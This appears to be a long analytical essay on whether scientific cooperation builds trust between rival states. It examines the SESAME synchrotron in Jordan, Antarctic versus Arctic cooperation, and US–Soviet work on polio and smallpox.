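States that share a river have to deal with each other, but membership of SESAME is voluntary. The laboratory is in Allan, north-west of Jordan's capital, Amman, and its eight members are Cyprus, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Jordan, Pakistan, Palestine and Turkey. Iran and Pakistan do not recognise Israel, Israel does not recognise Palestine, and Turkey does not recognise Cyprus, which is why supporters of science diplomacy cite SESAME so often. According to the news agency Petra, Jordan's Prince Hassan has described scientific work on the SESAME model as an effective way to reduce tensions and build trust. But Israel and Iran have fought two wars since June 2025.

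### A machine worth sharing

A synchrotron is a particle accelerator that produces extremely bright light. Magnets steer electrons around a ring at close to the speed of light, and the electrons give off light, much of it X-rays, whenever their path bends. Channels called beamlines carry the light to instruments, where researchers use it to see how the atoms in a sample are arranged or which elements it contains. Different teams can study a battery, a protein and the inside of a piece of ancient glass at the same time. This suits a region where few countries have enough specialists in any one field to make full use of a synchrotron, or enough money to build one. Zehra Sayers, a Turkish biophysicist who later chaired SESAME's scientific committee, told the European Molecular Biology Laboratory (EMBL) that she at first doubted there would be enough users, even with eight members.

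### From the Oslo Accords to the opening

The project began during a political thaw. In 1993, shortly after Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization signed the Oslo Accords, the Italian physicist Sergio Fubini told an Israeli colleague at CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, that it was time to test his idealism about joint Arab–Israeli science. The colleague, Eliezer Rabinovici, recalls in *From dreams to beams* (2023) that they travelled to Cairo and learned that President Hosni Mubarak had decided to keep politics out of scientific cooperation with Israel. In November 1995 about 100 scientists met in a Bedouin tent at Dahab, in Sinai. At the request of Egypt's higher education minister, they stood in silence for Israel's prime minister, Yitzhak Rabin, whom an Israeli extremist had killed a few weeks earlier.

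Arab–Israeli relations then worsened, and the group moved its meetings to Turin. There, in 1996, the German physicist Gus Voss suggested giving the Middle East a Berlin synchrotron, BESSY I, that was about to close. The German government agreed, as long as someone else paid to dismantle and ship it.

The next problem was that some of the governments would not sign a treaty with each other. Herwig Schopper, a former head of CERN who led the project, proposed that each government send its decision to join to UNESCO, the United Nations body for education and science. CERN had started in the same way in the 1950s. Iran and Israel could therefore both join SESAME without an agreement with each other. This also made membership weak evidence of a government's intentions toward its rivals, because it could join through UNESCO and still tell its public that it had no dealings with them.

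Jordan was the natural host because it had diplomatic relations with everyone involved. But when Schopper toured the region in 1999, he could not get a meeting with any Jordanian official. Toukan (2024), in *Herwig Schopper*, writes that Schopper then telephoned a Jordanian he had supervised as a student in Germany in the 1950s. The former student gave a dinner attended by an adviser to King Abdullah II, and the next day the king signed a letter offering to host the laboratory. The friendship between the two scientists helped secure the offer, but their countries, Germany and Jordan, were already on good terms.

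The founders later decided that a rebuilt machine would not attract good scientists, so they designed a new, more powerful ring and kept the Berlin parts to feed electrons into it. By 2008 the building was finished but almost empty, because the members could not afford the ring. Rabinovici asked Israel's finance ministry for $5 million, which agreed on condition that others contributed too. In March 2012 Iran, Israel, Jordan and Turkey each pledged $5 million.

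This pledge was the closest SESAME has come to a costly signal. Israel, Jordan and Turkey paid, but Iran has not, saying that international sanctions prevent it. Sanctions would block the payment whether or not Iran wanted to make it, so Israel could learn little about Iran's intentions from its failure to pay. The pledges did lead the European Union to add €5 million, which CERN used, working with SESAME, to design and buy the ring's magnets. King Abdullah opened the laboratory on 16 May 2017, and the first users arrived in July 2018.

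### Who runs it and who pays

A council of delegates from the member governments runs SESAME under statutes that the founders largely copied from CERN's. The council's presidents have all been former heads of CERN: Schopper, then Chris Llewellyn Smith, then Rolf Heuer. Iranian and Israeli delegates have both served as vice-presidents.

The members pay the running costs, which the council set at about $5.3 million for 2022, far less than other modern synchrotrons spend. Rabinovici wrote that he sensed indifference to the budget among many of those involved. Germany, Switzerland, Britain and Italy donated most of the beamline components, and the European Union paid for the solar plant that has supplied the laboratory's electricity since 2019. By 2025 only one beamline had come from a member, Turkey, which funded it and reserved part of its time for Turkish users.

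The argument that joint projects restrain governments by giving them something to lose is weak in SESAME's case. The members' annual budget for the laboratory is less than the price of two large modern air-defence missiles, and Europeans would bear much of the loss if it closed.

### Who has used it

Researchers apply for time on the machine, and an international panel ranks their proposals by scientific merit. Toukan, who is SESAME's director, has published the number of proposals from each country:

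| Country | Proposals | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Egypt | 156 | 21% |
| Turkey | 120 | 16% |
| Jordan | 92 | 13% |
| Iran | 90 | 12% |
| Pakistan | 74 | 10% |
| Cyprus | 30 | 4% |
| Palestine | 23 | 3% |
| Israel | 19 | 3% |
| Non-members | 125 | 17% |
| **Total** | **729** | |

The panel accepted 350 of the 729 proposals. If it accepted Israeli and Iranian proposals at the average rate, about nine Israeli projects and 43 Iranian ones received time on the machine. A project can bring one person or several, so these figures do not show how many Israeli and Iranian scientists have worked at Allan. They also stop at the end of September 2023, a week before Hamas attacked Israel, so they do not show how the wars since then have affected use.

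Neither Israel nor Iran was among the first users. The first group of 19 successful proposals came from Cyprus, Egypt, Jordan, Pakistan and Turkey, according to *SESAME hosts its first users* (2018). In Physics Today's *SESAME opens as a scientific beacon in the Middle East*, Roy Beck-Barkai, a biophysicist at Tel Aviv University, said Israel was absent partly because its scientists were used to going to European synchrotrons and were nervous about travelling to a Muslim country. Iranian researchers have more need of a machine in Jordan because European visas are harder for them to get.

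An Israeli team and an Iranian team could both use SESAME every year and never meet, because a team normally brings its own samples, uses one beamline for a few days and goes home to analyse the results. Even a large number of users from both countries would therefore not mean that they had worked together. The continuous teamwork that seems to improve attitudes most happens among SESAME's staff and committees, a much smaller group than its users.

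Some users do form international teams. Researchers from Italy, Jordan, Palestine, Switzerland and Turkey joined SESAME staff to study ancient glass, but those countries were not rivals. By March 2025 work at the laboratory had produced 133 papers, according to Lausi, Gillies and Heuer (2025) in *SESAME*. Neither they nor Rabinovici mention one written jointly by Israelis and Iranians, although they were all writing to show what the laboratory had achieved and such a paper would be good publicity. It would also be dangerous for its Iranian authors, since Iran tightened its laws in 2025 to allow death sentences for people convicted of cooperating with Israel.

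### Killings and wars

In 2010, bombs killed two Iranian scientists who had taken part in SESAME. Masoud Alimohammadi, a physicist at the University of Tehran, died in January, and Majid Shahriari, a nuclear engineer, died in November. Iran's government blamed the Israeli secret service, according to Science|Business' *Open Sesame*. Sixteen months after the second killing, Iran pledged money to SESAME alongside Israel.

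It is impressive that Iran stayed in SESAME after the killings, which might easily have ended the project. But if Israel was responsible for them, shared membership did not protect the scientists who took part. After 2010, an Iranian physicist had a new reason to worry about who might be watching the delegates at an international meeting. The killings probably made the personal contact that SESAME was meant to encourage more frightening for the Iranians.

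The rivalry between Iran and Israel has become much more violent since the laboratory opened. They fought mainly through allied militias and secret operations until April 2024, when Iran attacked Israel directly for the first time. In June 2025 they went to war. Israeli attacks killed almost 20 Iranian nuclear scientists, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Significance of the Targeted Nuclear Scientists in the 12-Day War*. The Algemeiner's *Israeli Scientists Scramble to Save Work After Iranian Missile Hits Labs* (2025) reported that an Iranian missile destroyed a building with dozens of laboratories at Israel's Weizmann Institute.

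The United States and Israel attacked Iran in late February 2026, and by early May their strikes had hit 30 Iranian universities, according to *Iran war hits ‘centres of hope’, halts science research* (2026). The fighting also reached Jordan, SESAME's host country. In September 2026 Iran said it had struck American assets there and in three other countries, and Jordan reported intercepting 10 of 13 ballistic missiles, according to Iran International, a Persian-language broadcaster based in London.

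In public, SESAME carried on with its ordinary business. Four months after the June war it invited proposals for April to September 2026. Its council met at the European synchrotron (ESRF) in Grenoble on 19 and 20 May 2026, about six weeks after the United States, Israel and Iran agreed to a two-week ceasefire. ESRF's (2026) report of the meeting listed all eight members, including Iran and Israel, but did not name the delegations that came. The published comments by Heuer and Toukan concerned scientific cooperation and did not mention the war. Much less is public about what staff and users did in either war, and an invitation to apply does not prove that any Israeli or Iranian travelled to Allan during the fighting.

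In July 2026 Llewellyn Smith, the former council president, published an opinion article, *We cannot let diplomatic conflicts stop scientists from working together*, which argued that political tensions are nothing new but that preventing or delaying collaboration is doing increasing harm. Supporters of SESAME can make this argument even if the laboratory has no effect on conflict, because it concerns the harm to science when governments obstruct collaboration.

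Membership has changed for reasons other than the wars. Bahrain was a founding member but dropped out before the opening. Pakistan has indicated that it is inclined to leave, though the ESRF still counted it as a member in May 2026. In 2023 the council approved Iraq as the first associate member, according to CERN's *SESAME, a growing focal point for regional scientific collaboration*. But when Germany signed as an associate in September 2026, Khaberni's *ألمانيا عضو منتسب في المركز الدولي لضوء السنكروترون (سيسامي)* (2026) described Germany as the first associate member, which suggests that Iraq never completed the process.

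### A parallel universe

SESAME's reputation as a peacemaker owes much to friendly press coverage. Physics Today's *SESAME physicists’ “indirect peacemaking” stirs little US interest* (2017) reviewed reports of the opening and found that many shared the theme that scientists from hostile countries would work side by side and help bring those countries together. Nobody had yet used the machine for research, so reporters could describe the ceremony and the plan but had no results to report.

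The same reports contained evidence against the theme. The Israeli newspaper *Haaretz* reported that Iranian scientists at the ceremony were reluctant to speak to Israeli journalists or reveal ties to Israeli researchers. At least one Palestinian delegate stayed away in solidarity with prisoners on hunger strike in Israel. Members also sometimes cooperated by avoiding contact. When Iran wanted to host a SESAME meeting, the Israeli participants helped by saying they would not apply to attend.

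In *SESAME*, Rungius, Flink and Riedel (2022) examined how the laboratory came about and whether its diplomatic ambition had succeeded. Rungius concluded that SESAME would be most effective as science diplomacy if it did not try to be science diplomacy, according to *Main Findings*, a summary by S4D4C, the European project that commissioned the case study. Some people had seen the public story about building bridges as a political agenda that conflicted with the scientific work. An Iranian official can defend access to X-rays much more easily than reconciliation with Israel, so publicity about peace can put members' participation at risk.

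The founders' reply is mostly about individuals. Rabinovici wrote that council meetings were almost always free of politics and felt like "a parallel universe" in which people from the region, each with their own scars and prejudices, worked together. At the opening, delegates from hostile governments listened to one another's speeches without walking out. Israeli scientists had done high-quality research at a facility in an Arab country for the first time. He thinks SESAME has proved that people in the Middle East can work together for a common cause.

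This is true, and it matters to anyone who thinks such cooperation impossible, but it is a much smaller claim than Prince Hassan's. The "parallel universe" also leaves the council badly placed to help with quarrels between governments. Delegates could cooperate because they left those quarrels outside, and when politics did come up, the council sometimes removed the item from the agenda. Rabinovici does not describe the council ever carrying a message between governments, which is the least that a channel between rivals would need to do.

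Lausi, SESAME's science director, and Heuer, its council president, wrote with Gillies of CERN that SESAME aimed to bring excellent science to the region and to give hostile countries a place to work together for peaceful ends. They wrote that the first aim had succeeded but the second "remains elusive". Their article appeared in September 2025, but its latest figures date from March, so they probably reached this view before Israel and Iran went to war.

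The wars do not prove that SESAME had no effect. A few hundred scientists could hardly have prevented the conflicts over Iran's nuclear programme and Gaza, but some of them may now think better of their neighbours. Researchers could find out by surveying applicants before the panel decides which proposals to accept, and again a few years later. They could fairly compare applicants who were narrowly accepted with those who were narrowly rejected.

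### CERN, the model

SESAME's founders drew hope from CERN, which European governments set up after the Second World War partly so that scientists from countries that had recently been enemies could work together. But by then, as Rabinovici points out, everyone knew who had won the war. France and West Germany had also agreed to pool their coal and steel in 1951, two years before they signed CERN's founding convention. CERN took less than ten years to set up, while SESAME took about 25 in a region where the conflicts had not ended and people disagreed about who was winning them. CERN may have helped Europeans to consolidate peace, but its history gives little reason to think that a laboratory can bring peace about.

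CERN later faced a situation closer to SESAME's. It began working with Soviet physicists in the 1960s and continued after the Soviet Union invaded Czechoslovakia in 1968 and Afghanistan in 1979. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, CERN's council suspended Russia's observer status. In December 2023 the council confirmed that it would let CERN's cooperation agreement with Russia lapse, and the agreement ended on 30 November 2024. Several hundred scientists at Russian institutes lost access to CERN. The council kept CERN's agreement with the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research, an international centre near Moscow, although Ukraine had wanted that agreement to end too.

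Rabinovici was president of CERN's council from Russia's invasion of Ukraine until the final decision on CERN's ties with Russia. In January 2023, while the council was considering what to do, he called the spirit of SESAME a lighthouse for it. CERN still chose to cut most of its ties with Russia, while SESAME kept Iran and Israel as members through two wars between them.

The difference probably comes more from who belongs to each organisation than from their spirit. Almost all of CERN's members supported Ukraine, and Russia had never been a member, so CERN could break with Russia and go on working. SESAME's members have no common side to take, and the laboratory depends on European donors who support it largely because it includes rivals. When Germany became an associate member in September 2026, Toukan said the country was investing in an oasis of peace, dialogue and stability. If the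 council expelled Iran or Israel, it would lose its best argument for that funding.

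## Why has polar cooperation held in the Antarctic and broken in the Arctic?

The two poles make a closer comparison than CERN and SESAME because several of the same states work at both. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the seven other Arctic states stopped most of their joint work with it in the region. Russian and Ukrainian diplomats still attend the same annual meetings on the Antarctic, and American officials inspected a Russian station there in January 2026.

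In the Antarctic, the 65-year-old rules against military activity and new territorial claims have held. But governments now rarely agree on anything new, and at least one has stopped practical work with Russia there too.

### From a year of research to a treaty

Seven countries claim parts of Antarctica: Argentina, Australia, Chile, France, New Zealand, Norway and the United Kingdom. Some of the claims overlap, and other countries do not recognise them (Secretariat of the Antarctic Treaty, 2023). In the 1940s and 1950s these disputes led to a contest that no claimant could easily drop. A government supports a claim to empty land by occupying and administering it, and if it ignores a rival's hut, it may seem to accept the rival's claim. Britain, Argentina and Chile therefore built bases near one another and exchanged protest notes. In 1952 an Argentine party fired over the heads of British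 men landing at Hope Bay, on the Antarctic Peninsula.

The International Geophysical Year (July 1957 to December 1958) brought many more people to the continent. Scientists in 67 countries measured the weather, the ice, the upper atmosphere and the earth's magnetism at the same time, and 12 of those countries worked in Antarctica, according to Hodder Education Magazines' *The Antarctic Treaty*. Delegates at a 1955 planning conference in Paris had agreed that the new stations would not affect anyone's territorial claims. The Americans built a station at the South Pole, and the Soviet Union built several in the sector that Australia claims.

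The Soviet government then made clear that its scientists would stay after the year ended. In May 1958 President Eisenhower invited the other 11 countries to negotiate. Their diplomats held about 60 secret meetings in Washington before the formal conference, and signed the Antarctic Treaty on 1 December 1959. It has four main rules for everything south of 60° south:

- Countries may use Antarctica only for peaceful purposes. They may not build military bases, hold manoeuvres or test weapons, although soldiers may support research, for example by flying in supplies.
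- Nothing a country does while the treaty is in force can strengthen or weaken a territorial claim, and nobody may make a new claim or enlarge an old one.
- Nobody may set off a nuclear explosion or dump radioactive waste.
- Any state with a vote at treaty meetings may send inspectors to any station. In the words that the treaty's secretariat quotes, all areas "shall be open at all times to inspection".

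The rule on claims ended the contest without deciding whose claims were valid. Argentina can run a school on land that Britain also claims, and Britain can ignore it without weakening its own claim. This works even if the two governments do not trust each other.

### Did the scientists bring about the treaty?

The usual account gives scientists much of the credit for the Antarctic Treaty. The 12 countries that worked in Antarctica during the International Geophysical Year were the 12 that signed it. The 1955 understanding about territorial claims looks like an early draft of the treaty's rule on them, and the preamble, in Umweltbundesamt's *Text of the Antarctic Treaty*, acknowledges what international research in Antarctica had contributed to knowledge. Physics Today's *The genesis of the International Geophysical Year* lists the treaty among the year's visible legacies. *A miracle of politics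 and science* (Griffiths, 2009) argues that genuine idealism and respect for good science shaped the treaty alongside national strategy.

Other historians give governments a larger role. Bulkeley (2009), in *The political origins of the Antarctic Treaty*, calls the usual account a "creation myth" that mixes an important truth with a good deal of misinformation. He thinks it flatters earth scientists and neglects the many non-scientists who had argued since 1910 for internationalising the continent. Diplomats had also discussed the central idea in 1948, when the United States proposed that it and the claimants govern Antarctica jointly, and Chile suggested freezing the claims for a few years instead.

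The Geophysical Year did not change every government's aims. Antonello's *Australia, the International Geophysical Year and the 1959 Antarctic Treaty* found that the Geophysical Year was not a major break for Australia, whose government held stubbornly to territorial sovereignty. The government could sign the treaty because its claim stayed intact. *Cold Calculations*, which draws on archives in several countries, rejects the view that the superpowers were benign leaders behind the nuclear ban. American negotiators had wanted to keep the option of peaceful nuclear explosions, and accepted a ban after Argentina pressed for one.

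The Arctic provides stronger evidence than any of these documents. The Geophysical Year covered the Arctic too, and American and Soviet scientists both worked on drifting ice there, but no Arctic treaty followed. In 1957 the United States finished a line of radar stations across Alaska and northern Canada to detect Soviet bombers. The Soviet Union vetoed an American proposal at the United Nations for an Arctic inspection zone in May 1958, the same week that Eisenhower sent out his Antarctic invitations. Eighteen months later it accepted unlimited inspection in Antarctica, where it had little to hide. If scientific cooperation were enough to demilitarise a region, it should have had some of that effect in the Arctic.

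The Geophysical Year best explains when the treaty came about and who signed it. In 1948 the United States had hoped to keep the Soviet Union out of Antarctica. Ten years later the Soviet Union had stations there, and the choice was between an agreement that included Moscow and the spread of the Cold War to the continent. The research changed the situation diplomats faced, but it did not have to change what they thought of one another. The treaty's terms follow from the governments' wish to avoid an expensive contest over land that none of them could yet use.

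Countries that joined the Antarctic Treaty after its original signatories get a vote only if they do substantial research in Antarctica. Once they have the vote, they have no legal duty to continue the research, as Daily Maverick (2025) points out. Twenty-nine states now have a vote, and since decisions need consensus, each has a veto. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Research Vessels and Scientific Leadership in Antarctica* notes the view that stations and ships also give a country a geopolitical presence. The number of Antarctic stations is therefore poor evidence of goodwill, since a government that only wants influence also has reason to build one.

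### The Falklands War

Britain and Argentina put the treaty to a severe test in 1982. They claim much of the same Antarctic territory, and on 2 April Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands, about 900 kilometres north of the treaty area. During the crisis, American analysts thought that fighting around the Falklands would make Argentine action in the Antarctic more likely, but they still put the chance at no more than one in ten unless Argentina suffered heavy naval losses. One restraint they listed was that every other treaty member, including the Soviet Union, would strongly oppose an attack.

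The Falklands War stayed just outside the Antarctic Treaty area. On 14 June 1982, the day Argentine forces surrendered in the Falklands, the treaty's voting members opened a meeting on Antarctic minerals in Wellington. Six days later, while the meeting continued, British forces retook Southern Thule, an island about 60 kilometres north of the treaty's boundary. A British minister told Parliament in July that the delegates had agreed on a procedure for further talks (Hansard, 1982). Talks resumed in Wellington in January 1983, when Britain was hoping for further rounds in Canberra and Bonn.

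The treaty did not stop two of its members from going to war, and nothing suggests that it shortened the fighting. It may have helped to limit where they fought. Capturing a British station could not have improved Argentina's legal claim, and would have angered governments whose support Argentina needed. But neither side had much reason to send ships into the Antarctic winter when it needed them elsewhere, so the war might have stayed north of 60° south even without the treaty.

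British diplomats did not take the treaty's survival for granted, to judge by a Foreign Office file in the National Archives titled *Effect of the Falkland Islands conflict on the Antarctic Treaty*. The war also left a grudge inside the treaty system. Britain objected for years to the members' plan for a permanent secretariat in Buenos Aires, and they settled the matter only in 2001, at a meeting in St Petersburg (MercoPress 2001).

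### What inspectors can see

Governments still use the right to inspect. The United States has made 16 unannounced inspections since 1961, more than any other country, according to the Modern War Institute at West Point. In 2020 an American team visited China's Qinling station during its construction (CSIS, *Antarctic Monitoring Tools in Action*). In January 2026 another spent five days inspecting Australian, Chinese, Indian and Russian stations. *The United States Staying the Course in Antarctica* (Muntean, 2026) described this as a surprise visit to answer questions about possible threats to American security. In May the treaty's members welcomed the inspectors' report (Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Host Country Communiqué*, 2026).

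Inspectors can tell whether a station has missiles or a garrison, but it is much harder for them to tell what a satellite dish is for. The Soufan Center (2026), an American research group, cites warnings that four Chinese stations can support BeiDou, China's equivalent of GPS, and that Qinling's ground station could collect signals from Australia and New Zealand. A Chinese embassy spokesperson has said that China's activities are consistent with the treaty.

 

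The United States has satellite ground stations in Antarctica too, and the treaty does not forbid them. Inspectors of AI projects would face a similar difficulty, since the same computers can serve civilian and military work. New stations need no international approval, and a country that meets environmental and transparency rules can build where it likes, according to CSIS's *What Can the United States Do*. China is planning a sixth station, and Russia intends to reopen one and build another.

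### Vetoes, krill and Ukraine

The treaty's members find it much harder to agree on new rules than to keep the old ones. Jiji Press' *Antarctic Treaty Meeting in Hiroshima Fails to Reach Accord* (2026) reports that an overwhelming majority at the May 2026 meeting wanted special protection for emperor penguins, but China and Russia opposed it. Disputes over Ukraine and other rivalries have also held up new voting members. Daily Maverick's *Japan repeats transparency fiction at global thermostat Antarctic Treaty Consultative Meeting* (2026) reports that Ukraine has blocked Belarus, while China and Russia have blocked Canada.

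The worst deadlock is in CCAMLR, the commission that manages fishing in the surrounding ocean. Its members, 26 countries and the European Union, also decide by consensus. In 2009 they committed to a system of marine reserves, but they have created only two. In October 2026 they failed to agree on another for the tenth year in a row (Heath 2026, *CCAMLR fails to establish a new marine protected area in Antarctica*). China and Russia have been the main opponents. China now appears to have announced a reserve of its own (Walters 2026, *China's Antarctic marine protected area has a Soviet name*).

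Much of the argument is about krill, the small crustaceans that penguins and whales eat and that trawlers catch for fish feed and health supplements. In 2024 the members did not renew a rule that had spread the catch over a wider area. In 2025 the fleet caught its entire quota of 620,000 tonnes so quickly that the fishery had to close early for the first time, according to WWF (2025).

Both sides of the dispute over Antarctic marine reserves appeal to science. In CCAMLR's *Report of the Forty-fourth Meeting of the Commission* (2025), China objects that many members accept weaker evidence for marine reserves than for krill fishing, while Belgium complains that some members do the reverse. More than 150 studies support the proposed reserve off the Antarctic Peninsula, so a shortage of research is probably not the obstacle, since these governments already know whether they want to fish.

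The war has also affected individual scientists. Ukraine told the same meeting that Russian authorities in occupied Crimea had imprisoned Leonid Pshenichnov, a biologist who had worked with the commission for decades, on charges related to his work for Ukraine's delegation. His twenty years of meetings with Russian colleagues did not protect him from imprisonment. Russia replied that matters concerning Russian citizens were within its own jurisdiction and did not belong on the agenda.

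Other contacts continue. The 2026 science programme of the Scientific Committee on Antarctic Research (SCAR, 2026) lists speakers from Russia's Arctic and Antarctic Research Institute alongside Western researchers. But the Russian embassy in New Zealand told Izvestia (2026), a pro-government Russian newspaper, that New Zealand had stopped practical cooperation with Russia in Antarctica, although a joint statement on such cooperation formally remains in force.

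### The Arctic Council before and after 2022

The Arctic Council has no comparable rules. Canada, Denmark, Finland, Iceland, Norway, Russia, Sweden and the United States founded it in 1996 to work together on the environment and sustainable development, and organisations of Arctic Indigenous peoples take part in its discussions. A footnote to the founding declaration states that the Council "should not deal with matters related to military security". Its working groups of scientists and officials produced major assessments of pollution and climate change, while each government went on planning its Arctic defences separately.

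For a time, Arctic science stayed separate from the conflict over Ukraine. Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, yet American and Russian officials went on jointly chairing negotiations for an agreement on Arctic science. The foreign ministers of the eight Arctic states signed it in Fairbanks, Alaska, in May 2017. Each government promised to make it easier for the others' researchers to enter with their equipment and samples, reach research sites and share data. These promises were subject to each country's own laws and included no right of inspection.

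On 3 March 2022, a week after the invasion of Ukraine, the seven other members announced that they would pause their participation in the Council, which Russia was then chairing. Work has come back in stages:

| Date | What resumed |
|---|---|
| June 2022 | The seven restarted projects that did not involve Russia |
| May 2023 | Russia handed the chair to Norway at an online meeting |
| August 2023 | All eight agreed to run working-group projects through written decisions |
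| February 2024 | The working groups began meeting again online, with Russia |
| May 2025 | Norway handed the chair to Denmark, also online |

Political meetings have not resumed, and Russia suspended its payments to the Council in 2024. On the Council's 30th anniversary in September 2026, Kommersant's *Семь бед, один совет* (2026) described much of its work as frozen because the Western members refused to cooperate with Russia. In December, a specialist at Moscow's Higher School of Economics told the state news agency Sputnik (2026) that the Council remained the only forum for all eight Arctic states, but restarting substantive dialogue soon was almost impossible. Russian officials blame the West for the pause without mentioning the invasion that prompted it.

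### What the break costs climate research

Russia has about half of the Arctic's coastline and vast areas of permafrost, the frozen ground that releases carbon as it thaws. *Towards an increasingly biased view on Arctic change* (López-Blanco et al., 2024) measured the effect of losing access to research stations there. It used climate-model estimates of eight variables, including temperature, snow depth and soil carbon, to compare conditions at sites in the largest network of Arctic land stations with conditions across the whole region. It then repeated the comparison without the Russian stations.

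The network of Arctic research stations already represented the region somewhat poorly, and removing the Russian stations made it much worse. For some variables, the resulting error in estimates of Arctic conditions was about as large as the change that models project from global warming by the end of the century. Satellites can fill some of the gap, but they cannot measure carbon deep in the soil.

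This loss was not enough to make either side restore the old arrangements. It gradually harms everyone who needs climate forecasts, while the seven governments expected immediate political damage from attending meetings that Russia chaired.

### Why the same war had different effects

| | Antarctic | Arctic |
|---|---|---|
| Military value | Low, though satellite stations may be raising it | High: Russian missile submarines, and the shortest routes for missiles and bombers between Russia and North America |
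| Resources | Mining ban since 1998; krill and fish in dispute | Oil, gas, minerals, fish and shipping already in use |
| Territory | Claims frozen | Land belongs to the eight states |
| Inspection | Any voting member, any station, any time | None under the Council |
| Cost of leaving | Loss of a veto, and a risk of reopening the claims | Loss of joint projects and data |

Differences in military value and resources probably explain why the Antarctic and the Arctic began with such different rules. Governments could give up military bases and mines in Antarctica because they had almost none there. To accept similar terms in the Arctic, Russia would have to give up its Northern Fleet bases and much of its gas industry. The negotiators of the 1959 Antarctic Treaty left minerals out because they judged it premature to cover them. Antarctic cooperation now works worst on krill, the main resource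 that countries can already harvest in large quantities.

The Arctic was just as valuable in 2017, when the eight governments signed their science agreement, so these differences do not explain the timing. What members would lose by leaving explains more of the reaction in 2022. The other seven governments could stop meeting with Russia without giving up any legal protection, since the Arctic Council had never offered them any against Russian forces. In the Antarctic, a walkout would have endangered the rules that keep soldiers out and territorial claims frozen, and the other members have no procedure for expelling Russia. A member can withdraw only after a failed attempt to amend the treaty, and the process takes years.

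There are only two poles, and they differ on every row of the table, so nobody can say exactly how much each difference matters. Cooperation in the Antarctic has lasted without friendship between the member states, while cooperation in the Arctic broke down despite decades of close work between scientists. The Antarctic Treaty settled military issues first and let research follow, whereas the Arctic Council excluded those issues and had no way to deal with them when war came.

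## Has joint work against disease made rival states trust each other?

Disease should be an easier subject for rivals to cooperate on than Arctic security, because an epidemic that crosses a border harms both sides and one government's success against it takes nothing from the other. The best-known example of such cooperation is the Cold War campaign that wiped out smallpox. An American ran the programme, and the Soviet Union supplied most of the vaccine. During the same years, the Soviet government was secretly developing smallpox as a weapon.

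### An American vaccine in the Soviet Union

The first polio vaccine, which Jonas Salk developed in the United States, was an injection of killed virus. Albert Sabin, a virologist in Cincinnati, developed another from live, weakened virus that children could swallow on a sugar cube. He needed to test it on millions of people, but by the late 1950s most American children had already received Salk's.

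In early 1956 the virologist Mikhail Chumakov led a Soviet medical mission to the United States and visited Sabin's laboratory. *Between East and West* (Vargha, 2014) describes how scientists, specimens and vaccine then crossed the Iron Curtain in both directions. The FBI and the State Department approved the exchange, although the Defense Department warned that the research could help in making biological weapons. According to Newsday, a 1958 agreement on official exchanges gave this kind of work a regular structure. Chumakov's group then organised the largest polio vaccine trial ever, with more than 16.5 million people across the Soviet Union.

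Sabin and Chumakov trusted each other, but many of their colleagues did not trust the other side. Domokos Boda, a Hungarian paediatrician whose government sent him to Moscow to assess Sabin's vaccine, met Soviet virologists who preferred Salk's because the Americans had tested it on their own people. Some suspected that Sabin's was an American plot to kill millions of Soviet children. American scientists wondered whether the Soviet results were false.

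The World Health Organization (WHO) responded to these doubts by sending Dorothy Horstmann, a polio specialist at Yale, to Poland, Czechoslovakia and the Soviet Union for seven weeks in 1959. She judged the vaccine safe and saw no reason to doubt how the Soviet authorities had tracked polio cases, but she could not say how well the vaccine worked because many of the children had already received Salk's. After her visit, Americans had more reason to believe the data, more because one of their own specialists had checked it, as in an Antarctic inspection, than because of any friendship.

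The goodwill did not outlast the epidemics. Vargha found that intensive cooperation ended once the disease was under control. The Cuban Missile Crisis came only three years after Horstmann's visit, and by 1966 a Hungarian health official was citing the vaccine as proof that socialist countries were ahead of capitalist ones.

### The campaign against smallpox

Smallpox was still killing about two million people a year in 1967. The Soviet Union had eliminated it at home by 1936, but travellers kept bringing it back from Iran and Afghanistan. In 1958 Viktor Zhdanov, the Soviet deputy health minister, asked the WHO's annual assembly to eradicate the disease worldwide. A Soviet delegation was attending the assembly for the first time since the organisation's founding ten years earlier. Manela's *A Pox on Your Narrative* connects the visit to Nikita Khrushchev's new policy of peaceful coexistence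 with the West.

The United States at first showed little enthusiasm for the smallpox programme. It was paying for a WHO campaign against malaria in which the Soviet Union had no role, and for several years the smallpox programme employed one medical officer in Geneva and four people in the field. By 1965 the malaria campaign was failing and the Vietnam War was damaging America's reputation in poorer countries. President Lyndon Johnson wanted a cheap, uncontroversial way to show support for international cooperation, so he promised to help end smallpox within a decade. American officials presented the decision abroad as a way of rising above the Cold War, but at home one of them called disease and poverty the best breeding place for communism.

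Both governments therefore joined for foreign policy reasons. CSIS's *Smallpox Eradication* likewise describes the rivalry as a major driver of the campaign, since each country wanted to show the world its strengths.

The Soviet and American contributions to the smallpox campaign complemented each other. The Soviet Union gave almost 1.7 billion of the roughly two billion doses of vaccine, and the United States gave about 190 million. The campaign cost $98 million, of which the United States paid $25 million directly. It was also the largest donor to the WHO, which together with other international bodies covered about a third of the cost. Donald Henderson, from the US Communicable Disease Center (CDC, now the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention), ran the programme from Geneva for eleven years, and laboratories in Moscow and Atlanta shared the advanced analysis of specimens.

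The Soviet government had wanted a Russian in charge. Henderson recalled that a Soviet official, Dmitry Venediktov, told him the Soviets had "checked you out" and decided he was an honest scientist. To protect the relationship, Henderson told colleagues to quietly resolve problems with the quality of Soviet vaccine.

Manela suggests that the cooperation worked partly because top leaders approved it and then gave it little attention, which left mid-level officials free to run it. The WHO also provided a neutral place to work, and took credit that neither superpower would have given the other. But leaders who gave the campaign little attention were unlikely to change their opinion of the rival because of it. Venediktov came to trust Henderson, though there is no sign that this changed Soviet leaders' view of their American counterparts.

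The last natural case of smallpox occurred in Somalia in October 1977. An international commission certified the disease's eradication in December 1979, the same month the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan. By the time the WHO's assembly accepted the finding in May 1980, the United States had restricted grain sales to the Soviet Union and was organising a boycott of the Moscow Olympics.

### The Soviet weapons programme

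The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing or possessing such weapons, in 1972 and ratified it in 1975, according to NTI's *Russia Biological Overview*. The treaty provided for no inspections. The Soviet leadership responded by expanding its weapons work, hiding much of the expansion inside Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian pharmaceutical company. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and the government blamed contaminated meat. Russian officials did not admit until 1992 that banned activities had continued up to March of that year, as The Independent's *Russia broke germ weapons ban* reported.

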